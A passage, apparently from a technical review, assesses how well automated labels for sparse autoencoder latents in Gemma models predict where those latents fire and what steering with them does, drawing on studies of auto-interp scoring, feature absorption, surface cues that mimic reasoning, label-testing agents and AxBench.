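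Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote labels from each latent's top five passages, using a version of EleutherAI's method. For the new method, it instead read natural language descriptions of the model's activations on those passages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the labels by detection and fuzzing on the passages ranked six to fifteen, mixed with passages from other latents.

Both kinds of label scored close to chance. On an embedding test, passages where the feature fired were only 0.01 to 0.02 closer to its label than passages where it didn't, and for about 40% of labels the passages where it didn't fire were closer.

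Latent 62551 shows how this can happen. Its top three passages are about selling on Redbubble, a print-on-demand marketplace, and a visitor who read only those would have good reason to think the latent is about Redbubble. EleutherAI's method labeled it as parts of the word "Redbubble" and common function words in instructions for using the site. The new method labeled it "E-commerce product listing and selling guide content patterns". Only the new label fits the fourth passage, which looks like a honey shop's FAQ page. Neither label fits the seventh passage, a release note about a bug fix, or the eighth, an encyclopedia-style article about Veerappan, an Indian forest bandit.

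The author was unsure whether the scores were near chance because the labels were bad or because the tests were "somewhat broken". In hindsight, the author also considered the split between the top five passages and the next ten inadequate, since labels based on the strongest passages are known to miss weaker activations. The tests also put the new method at a disadvantage because they compared its description of the model's state deep inside the network with the input text.

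The split may not fully explain the near-chance scores. For a latent that fires hundreds of times in the sample, passages six to fifteen are still among its strongest activations, and they should be easier to describe than the weak ones in EleutherAI's tests. The number of test passages isn't the main problem either, since with about 20 for each of 40 latents, a true average of 0.75 would be very unlikely to come out near 0.5. Running a few latents with obvious, hand-checked labels through the same code as a control would have helped more than adding passages. If those labels had also scored near chance, the fault would have been in the tests.

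The result is a good reason to distrust labels based on five passages at this layer, but it is too uncertain to establish an error rate for Gemma Scope 2.

### Good scores from random models

A label can be accurate without reflecting anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on versions of these models with random weights. For some versions, they replaced the trained weights with noise of the same average and spread, and for others they used the weights from before training.

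Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 latents from each SAE. On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector scored near chance. In the smallest models, the trained versions more clearly outscored the random ones.

This makes sense because a random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can find a latent that fires on one word, and a language model can label it correctly. The latents from random models responded to one or a few distinct tokens, while latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety. The scores did not reflect this difference because they measured whether a latent had a pattern that someone could describe, however simple.

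In a related test for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B while keeping some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on auto-interp, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The researchers concluded that such scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful directions.

One of their restrictions required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to the starting point, so these SAEs had plenty of room to learn. The random Pythia models are stronger evidence because they had learned nothing.

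### How much the test itself matters

A latent's score also depends on which passages happen to be in the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored about 250 latents per experiment in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variation in the scores that came from stable differences between latents:

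$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

They count reliability below 0.5 as poor. When they drew a new random set of passages, the reliability of detection scores was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus, and the reliability of simulation scores was slightly below zero. For both methods, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another little or no more than they would by chance. Average scores were steadier, with Pythia's mean detection score staying between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of text.

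Reliability can also be low because the latents were about equally good, so there were few stable differences to find. Either way, a single score on a feature page is a poor basis for preferring one latent to another.

Fuzzing was also sensitive to wording. When the researchers paraphrased the labels, its reliability was about 0.25, while detection's was above 0.8, even though fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in EleutherAI's study. Fuzzing may still be useful for comparing averages over many labels, but a single fuzzing score is weak evidence of a label's accuracy.

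Chen found a flaw in the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia has stored. The code that marked tokens put more marks in passages where the latent was silent than in passages where it fired, with averages of 19.9 and 9.2 in the Gemma runs. A rule that was given the number of marks in the silent passages, but not the label, scored 0.981, while the language models that judged the same runs scored 0.794. The Gemma figures cover only 27 runs on 12 latents, but 1,001 runs on GPT-2 Small gave a similar result.

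The judges were probably not exploiting the flaw. When Chen rebuilt the GPT-2 tests without it, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score a rule can get without reading the label, and repeating the test with shuffled labels. EleutherAI ran this second kind of check with random labels, which scored 0.51.

### What a good score supports

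Suppose the browser latent's page showed a detection score of 0.90 for the label "Chrome browser and related products". If the test used fresh passages from the latent's whole range of activations, and shuffled labels scored near 0.5, a reader could believe that the latent usually fires in text about Chrome and rarely in unrelated text. That would be enough to shortlist the latent for an experiment.

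The score would still not show whether the latent fires on most mentions of Chrome, whether it also fires on mentions of Firefox, or whether Gemma uses it for anything. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs on eight measures and found that gains on the usual indirect measures did not reliably carry over to practical tasks.

A low auto-interp score doesn't always mean that a latent is hard to interpret. The sensitivity researchers inspected latents with high sensitivity and low auto-interp scores. Most looked interpretable, and the researchers attributed the low scores mainly to noise in the automated test.

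A latent used as a detector needs to be scored on the kind of text it will monitor. For a chat monitor, that means running the latent on a large sample of real chats, with the concept as rare as it normally is, and counting how many of the flagged chats contain the concept.

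## Where have labels misled users, and which checks expose the error?

Researchers found most of the known errors by deliberately testing latents and seeing that they behaved differently from their labels or apparent meanings. These tests show that a user could be misled, but documented cases of someone relying on a wrong label for a Gemma latent and later discovering the mistake are much harder to find. The closest cases are published studies that identified certain latents with reasoning. Those researchers generally chose their latents by comparing activations on two kinds of text, so Neuronpedia's labels were not the main reason for that identification.

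### Labels that fit only the strongest passages

A label written from a latent's strongest passages can be wrong about the rest, as with the Redbubble latent in Gemma Scope 2.

A latent's strongest passages are a tiny part of the evidence about it. Latent 4897 is in the 16,384-latent residual stream dictionary for layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B. Its Neuronpedia page gives an activation density of 0.724%, or about 22,800 firings in the usual sample of 3.1 million tokens. A reader who looked at 20 top passages with five firings in each would see 0.4% of those firings, all from the passages where the latent fires most strongly. Its density is typical for the dictionary, where 119 latents fire on an average token, giving an average density of 0.726%.

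A user can check a label by reading passages from the whole activation range. A user who can code can run ordinary text through Gemma and the dictionary, sort the feature's firings by strength into ten equal groups, and read a few passages from each. If the label fits the top group but not the fifth, it describes only the strongest firings. For a rougher check, the user can enter ordinary paragraphs in the test box on the feature page and look for weak activations on words unrelated to the label.

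A label that fits only the passages where a feature activates strongly is usable for counting activations above half the maximum, but not for counting all activations.

### Labels that are too broad, and labels that disagree

If an explainer is given only Java error messages, the marked tokens show which words activate the feature in those messages, but not whether similar words would also activate it. The explainer has to infer how far the pattern extends, and its label is often too broad.

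*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a label that was too broad in the 131,000-latent dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B-IT. The ordinary method described latent 1 as responding to mentions of Java exceptions in code and logs, especially invalid-argument errors. When the researchers tested the latent on new text, it responded to the string "IllegalArgument" and only weakly to "Exception". A user who wanted a latent for Java errors in general would have picked the wrong one. GPT-5 wrote the label, so a stronger explainer than Neuronpedia's usual ones can still make this mistake.

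A test can also confirm a label and show its limits. The same study examined latent 5125 at layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B, which had a label about locks that coordinate parallel threads in a program. The latent fired on such code in Python, C++ and Java, but not on "He turned the lock on the door."

Random test passages rarely expose a label that is too broad, so Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, looked for near misses, sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent. They found that existing labels tend to be too broad and don't account for latents with several meanings. They also improved the labels by dividing them into separate components and refining them over several rounds. For the Java latent, a near miss might be a log entry with a different exception, such as "NullPointerException". Near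 misses don't reveal labels that are too narrow. To find those, the user needs to look for text outside the label that still activates the latent, and passages with weaker activations are a good place to start.

Latent 4897 has three labels that disagree, and one sentence is enough to separate them: "I doubt it, but the answer was wrong."

| Label | Method and explainer | Where the latent should fire |
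|---|---|---|
| "expressions of doubt or questioning of ideas and beliefs" | Older method based on OpenAI's, GPT-4o mini | "doubt" |
| "Text before 'missing', 'erred', 'wrong', 'incorrect'" | November 2025 method, Gemini 2.0 Flash | "was" |
| "errors and mistakes" | November 2025 method, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | "wrong" |

The last two labels come from the same method, so the difference between them is due to the explainer or to chance. Running each explainer several times would show which.

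The second label can't be literally true, because a latent can't respond to a word that comes later. At most, the latent fires where the earlier text makes "wrong" likely to come next.

The page lists the ten tokens that the latent promotes most, all of them forms or fragments of "wrong", "incorrect", "mistaken" and "misunderstood", with "wrong" first at 1.36. None expresses doubt, which favours the two newer labels, although promoted tokens don't show where a latent fires. The latent's density is evidence against those labels. It fires about once every 138 tokens, far more often than words like "wrong" and "mistaken" occur in ordinary English, so it must either fire on many tokens around each such word or respond to something much broader.

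All three labels could be partial descriptions of one pattern. Text that questions a belief often leads to a statement that the belief is wrong, so a latent that responds to the questioning could also help predict the word. Nobody seems to have tested this hypothesis or reported being misled by any of the labels. But one user searching for "doubt" and another searching for "errors" could both choose this latent, and each would have a label that seemed to confirm the choice.

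### Absorption

A latent can also fail to activate on text that fits its label. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption*, using a spelling task on Gemma 2 2B. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input, to recognise the first letter of a token. They then compared each probe with the latent that best matched it.

At layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score of 0.81 implies that it fired on at least 68% of the tokens that start with S. But it did not fire on "short", even though the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction also contains a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as latent 6510's, but latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount.

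The researchers then set latent 1085's activation to zero, which affected the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent. The large effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before zeroing its activation. Both labels would therefore be incomplete, because "starts with S" omits an exception and "short" leaves out the spelling information.

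Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and they show that the training objective rewards it. Suppose a parent concept ("starts with S") has direction **p** and a child concept ("short") has direction **c**. Both directions have length 1, they are perpendicular, and the child never occurs without the parent. An SAE can absorb a share δ of the parent by changing two vectors:

$$\text{parent's encoder: } p - \delta c \qquad\qquad \text{child's decoder: } c + \delta p$$

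On the word "short", the activation is **p** + **c**. The parent latent now fires with strength 1 − δ and the child latent with strength 1, and together they rebuild

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

The reconstruction is perfect for any δ from 0 to 1, but the total strength falls from 2 to 2 − δ. If the two concepts occur together on a share *q*₂ of inputs and the parent occurs alone on a share *q*₁, the average L1 penalty is proportional to

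$$q_2(2-\delta) + q_1$$

The average sparsity penalty is lowest when δ = 1 and the parent latent does not fire at all on "short". For example, if the parent feature occurs on 25% of inputs and the child feature on 5%, full absorption cuts the average from 0.30 to 0.25. Gemma Scope's L0 penalty gives the same two totals, but the total falls only once the parent latent's activation drops below its threshold. The penalty therefore favours an arrangement that makes the labels less reliable. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that only the reconstruction term in an SAE's loss is directly tied to the model's behaviour.

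Chanin and colleagues confirmed the argument on artificial data with these frequencies. When four concepts occurred independently, a small SAE recovered all of them. When one concept (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), absorption occurred. When the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone otherwise, absorption was partial. The parent latent still fired when both were present, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

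In real models, the researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including Gemma Scope's residual stream dictionaries with 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Wider and sparser dictionaries showed more absorption. The researchers consider their figures underestimates because they counted only cases where the main latents didn't activate at all and one other latent clearly had the largest effect. Their method doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to another token.

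Karvonen and colleagues later improved the measurement by also counting partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's role. Their version measures how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction instead of removing latents. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes this approach as more consistent across layers.

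New training methods can reduce absorption considerably. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports much less absorption at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B than in ordinary SAEs. At the same layer, *C²R* (2026) cut an absorption score from 0.199 to 0.043 with an extra training penalty, but the SAE preserved the model's predictions slightly less well. A weaker penalty gave a score of 0.059 without this loss. Absorption was no worse for rare letters.

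None of this fixes the dictionaries DeepMind released in 2024. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, which *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes as known to reduce absorption. But the Matryoshka results come from separately trained SAEs, so they don't measure the absorption rate in Gemma Scope 2.

Claims about reduced absorption also need careful reading, because "absorption" has several meanings. *HiPACE* (2026) separates whether a dictionary contains a direction for the parent concept from whether the parent latent misses some of that concept's cases. For example, latent 6510 has the right direction for "starts with S" but still misses "short". People who use a latent as a detector need to check for missed cases, which the Matryoshka results also concern.

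A feature page is unlikely to expose absorption, because its top activations show only where a latent fires, and absorption stops a latent from firing on some text that fits its label. Users can check for this by testing the latent on text that certainly fits the label. Lin's test of a "z" latent on 427 Scrabble words is a good example. If a latent misses 5% of such words, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one miss. When the latent misses a word, the user can run a prompt search to see which latents fire on it instead. If one specific to that word fires strongly, that suggests absorption, and removing that latent while the model runs, as Chanin and colleagues did, can confirm it.

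Spelling labels are easy to check because anyone can list every example that fits. For a label such as "deceptive statements", somebody would first have to collect and classify examples. The "short" case shows how a user could be misled, but it doesn't document anyone who was. An unnoticed gap in a latent for deception would matter far more than one in a latent for spelling.

### Surface cues that look like reasoning

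Some latents fire far more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. This does not show that they represent reasoning, because reasoning traces also contain many stock phrases, such as "First, I need to" and "Wait". A latent that responds only to these phrases would separate the two kinds of text just as well.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested which explanation was right. They compared 1,000 pieces of text from each of two sets of reasoning traces with 1,000 from the Pile and ranked latents by how differently they fired. For each model layer and set of traces, they kept the top 100 latents as candidates. They then took ordinary text, inserted a few of the words that activated each candidate most, and measured the change with Cohen's *d*:

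$$d = \frac{\text{mean activation with insertion} - \text{mean activation without}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. The researchers tried several ways of inserting the words and used the most effective one for each latent. The table gives the results for the Gemma models, with ranges across layers and sets of traces.

| Model | Layers | At least a small effect | A large effect |
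|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, chat | 17, 22, 27 | 45–83% | 23–54% |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat | 17, 22, 27 | 72–90% | 39–66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 43–56% | 1–2% |

Word insertion therefore explains many candidates in Gemma Scope 2, but it is a weaker explanation for the first release.

Averages can also overstate the effect. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, insertion closed 94% of the gap in mean activation between ordinary and reasoning text, which Ma and colleagues describe as parity. It closed only 36% of the gap in median activation. A minority of latents with very large activations probably accounts for much of the rise in the mean.

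The researchers ran a different test on the latents that had barely responded to insertion. Gemini 3 Pro examined a latent's strongest passages and proposed a pattern. It then wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and rewrote the reasoning passages without the pattern. An example counted against the latent if the non-reasoning text produced more than half of the latent's maximum activation on reasoning text, or if the activation on a rewritten passage fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind.

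None of the 248 latents in the main experiments or the 80 from Gemma 2 passed as a genuine reasoning latent. One of the failures, latent 13118 at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, fired on a passage that split 63 × 400 into 63 × 4 and a multiplication by 100. According to Gemini, the latent responds to words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text. It also fired strongly on an invented passage about packing china, in which the writer plans to wrap the plates separately.

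One could object that planning how to pack china is a form of reasoning. The rewrites of this latent's reasoning passages are also imperfect, since one mentions shortcuts for multiplying large numbers but doesn't work through any. Latent 1123 is a clearer case. It did not fire on a rewritten problem that still subtracted 4 stickers from 7 but no longer contained phrases such as "First, I should consider". It also fired on text about stocking a break room "effectively" and "thoroughly".

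The test is also very strict. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, so it had up to 50 attempts to find three failures. The test can show that a latent doesn't track reasoning exactly, but not how often it fails on ordinary text. Running the same procedure on latents with uncontroversial meanings, such as a particular word, would help show how much of the result is due to the test's strictness.

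Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might favour cues. In their simplified model, a reasoning activation has a fixed part, the cue, and a part that varies between examples and is spread over *m* directions. A sparsity penalty removes small components. If the variable part has total size *b* and the penalty is λ, the share of its energy (squared size) that survives is on average at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

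Suppose the cue and the variable part both have size 1 and λ is 0.4. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8. If the variable part covers 100 directions, at most 5.4% of its energy survives, and with 400 directions, less than 0.01% does. The model assumes an L1 penalty, but TopK gives a similar result. Gemma Scope's thresholds also remove small components, so the problem probably applies there too. The paper presents the model only as motivation for its experiments. It also stresses that reasoning could be spread over many latents or mixed with cues in a single one, and the experiments rule out neither possibility.

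The evidence that people were misled is strongest for this error. Ma and colleagues list several earlier studies that interpreted differences in activation as signs of reasoning. They also tested the dictionary that Galichin and colleagues made in 2025 for a DeepSeek reasoning model, and 59–77% of the candidate latents responded to inserted words. But Ma and colleagues chose those candidates themselves, so the result casts doubt on the selection method without refuting the interpretation of each latent in the earlier work.

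The same checks work for other abstract labels, such as "deception" or "uncertainty". A user can insert the words that most strongly activate the latent into unrelated text, then express the concept without those words, and see whether the latent fires in each case. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that the test has to match the claim about the latent. If somebody replaces the word "therefore", a latent for that word should stop firing, but a latent for logical deduction should still fire.

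### Agents that test labels by experiment

These checks take a lot of work, and language models can do some of it. In Han and colleagues' system, SAGE, GPT-5 first writes four hypotheses about a latent from its top ten passages on Neuronpedia. For each hypothesis, it writes text that should activate the latent, runs the text through the model, and uses the result to decide whether to accept, reject or refine the hypothesis or try a different test. The final label combines the hypotheses it accepted, so it can cover a latent with two meanings.

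The researchers compared SAGE with labels that GPT-5 wrote in a single step, as Neuronpedia's explainers do. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written to fit the label, that activate the latent at least half as strongly as the strongest of its top ten passages. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on other passages. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B.

| Layer | Generative, single step | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, single step | Predictive, SAGE |
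|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

At three of the four layers, at least 64% of the sentences written from single-step labels failed to activate the latent strongly. This suggests how often such a label could mislead a user, although some of those sentences would still have activated the latent more weakly.

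SAGE has an advantage on generative accuracy because it improves its labels by writing sentences and checking whether they activate the latent, which is also how generative accuracy is measured. Its smaller gains in predictive accuracy are probably a fairer guide to how much better the labels are. The study covers only ten latents per layer. One appendix example can't be looked up because its index, 148551, is out of range for a dictionary of 16,384 latents.

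Cost limits the use of such agents. SAGE uses about 26,500 tokens in each round of testing, roughly 27 times as many as EleutherAI used to write a whole label. A team could afford this for the dozen latents in an experiment, but it would be very expensive for the 30 million in the first release.

### How long to keep testing

A person or agent who keeps testing a label on new sentences until the results look bad enough will reject some good labels by chance, and one who stops at the first encouraging result will accept some bad ones. Anytime-valid tests solve the first problem by letting people check the evidence after every trial. Amir Asiaee's *Certified interventional fidelity* (2026), which *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) cites, applies these tests to causal claims in interpretability.

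Many of these tests use e-values. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines an e-value as a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. A test that rejects the hypothesis when the e-value reaches 1/α has a probability of at most α of rejecting a true hypothesis, so the threshold for a 5% risk is 20.

The idea is easy to adapt to labels. Suppose that a user wants to test the claim that a latent fires on at least 95% of words that start with S, and suspects that the true figure is nearer 80%. The user draws words at random, starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each word:

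- If the latent is silent, multiply by 0.20 / 0.05 = 4.
- If the latent fires, multiply by 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84.

If the latent fires on 95% of the words, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84, which is 1. If it fires on more of them, the average is lower. If it failed to fire on three of the first nine words, the score would be about 23, which is enough to reject the claim and stop testing.

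Estimating a failure rate requires a random sample of words. If the user or an agent instead picks words that seem unlikely to activate the latent, a single failure still disproves the claim that it always fires, but the results don't show how often it fails. Ma and colleagues' counterexamples have this limitation.

### Checking latent 4897

The checks can be combined into a seven-step procedure. For latent 4897, the first two steps need only its feature page, and the other five are proposals that still need testing.

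1. Turn each label into a prediction. In "I doubt it, but the answer was wrong", the three labels predict firing on "doubt", "was" and "wrong".

2. Compare the predictions with the numbers on the page. The top logits favour words for error, but the latent fires too often for such words alone to explain it.

3. *Proposal:* Enter the sentence in the test box, along with about ten others that contain both doubt and an error in different words. If the latent fires in more than one of the predicted places, each label may be partly right.

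4. *Proposal:* Keep one word fixed and change what comes before it. Compare the activation on the last word of "The teacher crossed it out because the answer was" with the last word of "The teacher gave it full marks because the answer was". If the latent helps to predict "wrong", it should fire more strongly in the first.

5. *Proposal:* Try near misses. "I have no doubt that she is right" contains the word "doubt" without questioning anything, and "a margin of error of three points" mentions error without a mistake. Firing on these would suggest that the latent responds to vocabulary.

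6. *Proposal:* Test known positives that avoid the obvious words, such as "She added the bill twice and got a different total each time." Collect a large set of passages about mistakes, draw from it at random and keep an e-value. For any passage on which the latent is silent, use prompt search to look for a more specific latent that fires instead.

7. *Proposal:* Run several million tokens of fresh text, sort the firings into ten groups by strength, and read ten passages from each. Record how many fit each label. If the top group is about errors and the others are mostly about disputed claims, "text that questions a claim, most strongly where 'wrong' is likely to follow" would be a better label than any of the three.

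## Does a label predict what steering will do?

A label often does not predict what steering will do. The checks on latent 4897 concern the text it fires on, so they do not show what Gemma will write when the latent is turned up. In a benchmark built from Neuronpedia's labels, steering with a latent produced the labelled concept far less reliably than asking for it in the prompt. Latents chosen for their effect on the output steer more reliably, but a feature page does not show which latents these are.

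### How the steering tool works

Steering on Neuronpedia takes five steps:

1. The user chooses a latent, from a search or from its feature page.
2. The user sets a strength, α. A negative strength pushes the model away from the latent's direction.
3. The user enters a prompt.
4. While the model runs, Neuronpedia adds α times the latent's direction to the residual stream at each token.
5. The site shows the steered output next to the default output.

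If **h**ₜ is the residual stream at token *t* and **d** is the latent's direction, step 4 is

$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha\,d$$

The same addition happens at every token, whether or not the latent would have fired there.

Suppose a toy model has two coordinates and is choosing between the words "woman" and "hair". The activation is (4, 1) and the latent's direction is (0.6, 0.8). The output vectors are (2, −1) for "woman" and (0, 2) for "hair", so the default scores are 7 and 2.

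| Strength α | Steered activation | Score of "woman" | Score of "hair" | Probability of "hair" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 1) | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | (4.6, 1.8) | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2% |
| 4 | (6.4, 4.2) | 8.6 | 8.4 | 45% |
| 10 | (10, 9) | 11.0 | 18.0 | 99.9% |

At a strength of 1, "hair" becomes three times as likely, but the model will almost always still write "woman", so the user sees no change. At 4, either word could come next, and the rest of the sentence still affects which one does. At 10, "hair" is much more likely than "woman". Because the tool repeats the addition at each token, the model will probably keep writing "hair" at the tokens that follow.

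A real model also rescales the residual stream before using it. When α is very large, the rescaled vector at every position points almost entirely along **d** and retains little information about the sentence so far.

Real latents behave much the same way. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* gives the example of latent 8827 at layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model, whose top logits are all forms of "hair". With the prompt "She saw a", steering at low strength had no visible effect, and the model wrote about a woman dressed in black. At a well-chosen strength, it wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At high strength, it repeated "hair" until the text ended.

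### Adding and clamping

Some researchers clamp a latent instead, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value *c*. If the latent's normal activation is *f*(**h**), clamping changes the stream to

$$h' = h + \big(c - f(h)\big)\,d$$

Suppose a latent is inactive on one token and fires at 3 on another. Adding 5 raises its contribution to 5 on the first token and 8 on the second, while clamping the latent to 5 gives 5 on both.

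The difference matters more when someone wants to suppress a concept. Clamping to zero, also called ablation, removes the latent's contribution where it was active and leaves other tokens unchanged. Adding −5 also changes tokens where the latent was inactive, pushing them in a direction the SAE never uses, because its activations cannot be negative. A strange result from negative steering is therefore weak evidence of what the latent normally does.

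Steering strengths are also hard to compare between studies. Some researchers measure strength in multiples of the latent's own maximum activation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* uses multiples of the strongest activation of any latent on the prompt, and it replaces the residual stream with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. A strength of 10 may therefore change the model's activations much less in one setup than in another.

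### Why a latent's cause and effect can differ

The encoder vector that makes a latent fire is separate from the decoder direction that steering adds. Text that activates a latent is mostly evidence about the encoder vector. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the two in Gemma Scope's residual stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers.

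Even if the two vectors were identical, a label could correctly describe what activates a latent and still mislead a user about what steering with it does. Latent 9508 at layer 8, another example from *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, fires strongly on the word "primary", so "the word 'primary'" would be a correct label based on its top activations. But when the researchers turned it up high, the model mostly repeated "school", as if continuing a phrase that began with "primary". At medium strength, it wrote about a teacher. The study counts that as no effect, though it could be an early sign of the same association.

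This makes sense for a model that predicts the next token. The current word helps predict what follows it, so a latent that detects one word may well promote another.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing directly whether a label predicts what steering will do. For each layer tested, it took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, steered with each latent, and checked whether the output contained the concept in its label. The tests used residual stream dictionaries to steer the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B at layers 10 and 20 and Gemma 2 9B at layers 20 and 31.

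To steer with an SAE latent, the researchers added its direction, with a strength equal to a chosen factor times the latent's maximum activation on Neuronpedia. For each concept, they tried a range of factors, chose the best on some instructions and tested it on others. A poor result is therefore unlikely to be due to a badly chosen strength.

A language model judged each response to an ordinary instruction on three points, each from 0 to 2: whether it contained the concept (*c*), whether it followed the instruction (*i*) and whether it was fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

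$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero. A response that follows the instruction perfectly but never mentions hair scores 0, and so does one that just repeats the word "hair" a hundred times. This suits steering because strengths that are too low or too high get no credit.

The table shows the results for the 9B model.

| Method | How it steers | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
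|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Trains an edit to the model's activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Trains a small change to the model's weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for each concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | Adds the difference between average activations on text with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
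| SAE | Adds the direction of the latent with the label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | Adds the direction of the latent that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Averaged over both models, prompting scored 0.894, DiffMean 0.239 and SAEs 0.165. If the judge's three marks are combined for each response before averaging, the lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means at most about one response in six scored above zero. DiffMean, the simplest method that needs example texts, was clearly better than SAEs at layer 20 but only slightly better at layer 31. SAEs were also not competitive when AxBench tested whether each method could detect a concept in text.

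Wu and colleagues warn that the quality of the labels may have limited SAEs' performance. If Neuronpedia has labelled a latent wrongly, steering with it will fail even if another latent in the dictionary would have worked. The SAE-A row partly tests this explanation, because it reports results for whichever latent best separates text with the concept from text without it, regardless of the existing label. It scored about the same, so better labels of the usual kind, which describe when a latent fires, would probably not have helped much. This is consistent with the "primary" example, where the latent that best detects a word is not the one that makes the model write it.

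AxBench also measures whether a latent's label predicts its steering effect, which is a stricter test than whether the effect is understandable. This strictness matters less to someone browsing. A latent that made Gemma write about a closely related concept could score zero, although a visitor might find its effect clear.

Neuronpedia's *AxBench* section now hosts a dictionary of about 16,000 directions for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B-IT, found with ReFT-r1, one of the winning methods. Training starts with a concept and finds a direction for it, so nobody has to guess a label afterwards. However, the dictionary can contain only concepts that somebody thought to include.

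### Choosing latents by their effect

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue that SAEs did badly in AxBench partly because the benchmark used the wrong latents. They gave each latent two scores, both based on the 20 output tokens that its direction promotes most.

The input score is the share of the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly that are also on that list. It is high if the latent promotes the same words that activate it. For the output score, the researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turned the latent up strongly. They found the listed token that the model then ranked highest, and calculated

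$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where *r* is the token's rank, *p* its probability and |*V*| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in *P* over the model's default output. It is close to 1 if steering makes a listed token almost certain to come next. The "primary" latent had an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" latent had scores of 0 and 0.808.

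The researchers measured 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using the residual stream dictionaries with 16,384 latents. Input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero in the first half of each model, and the pattern reversed in the last third. Latents in the layers between typically scored low on both. Few latents scored high on both, so a user who picks a latent because its promoted words match its top activations will usually get a poor one for steering.

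Steering can produce a word that often follows the expected one instead of the expected word itself. Latent 6820 at layer 18 of the 2B model promotes "contact" most, but steering with it repeatedly produced "lenses". Latent 448 at layer 20 promotes "missions" most, but steering with it produced "statement".

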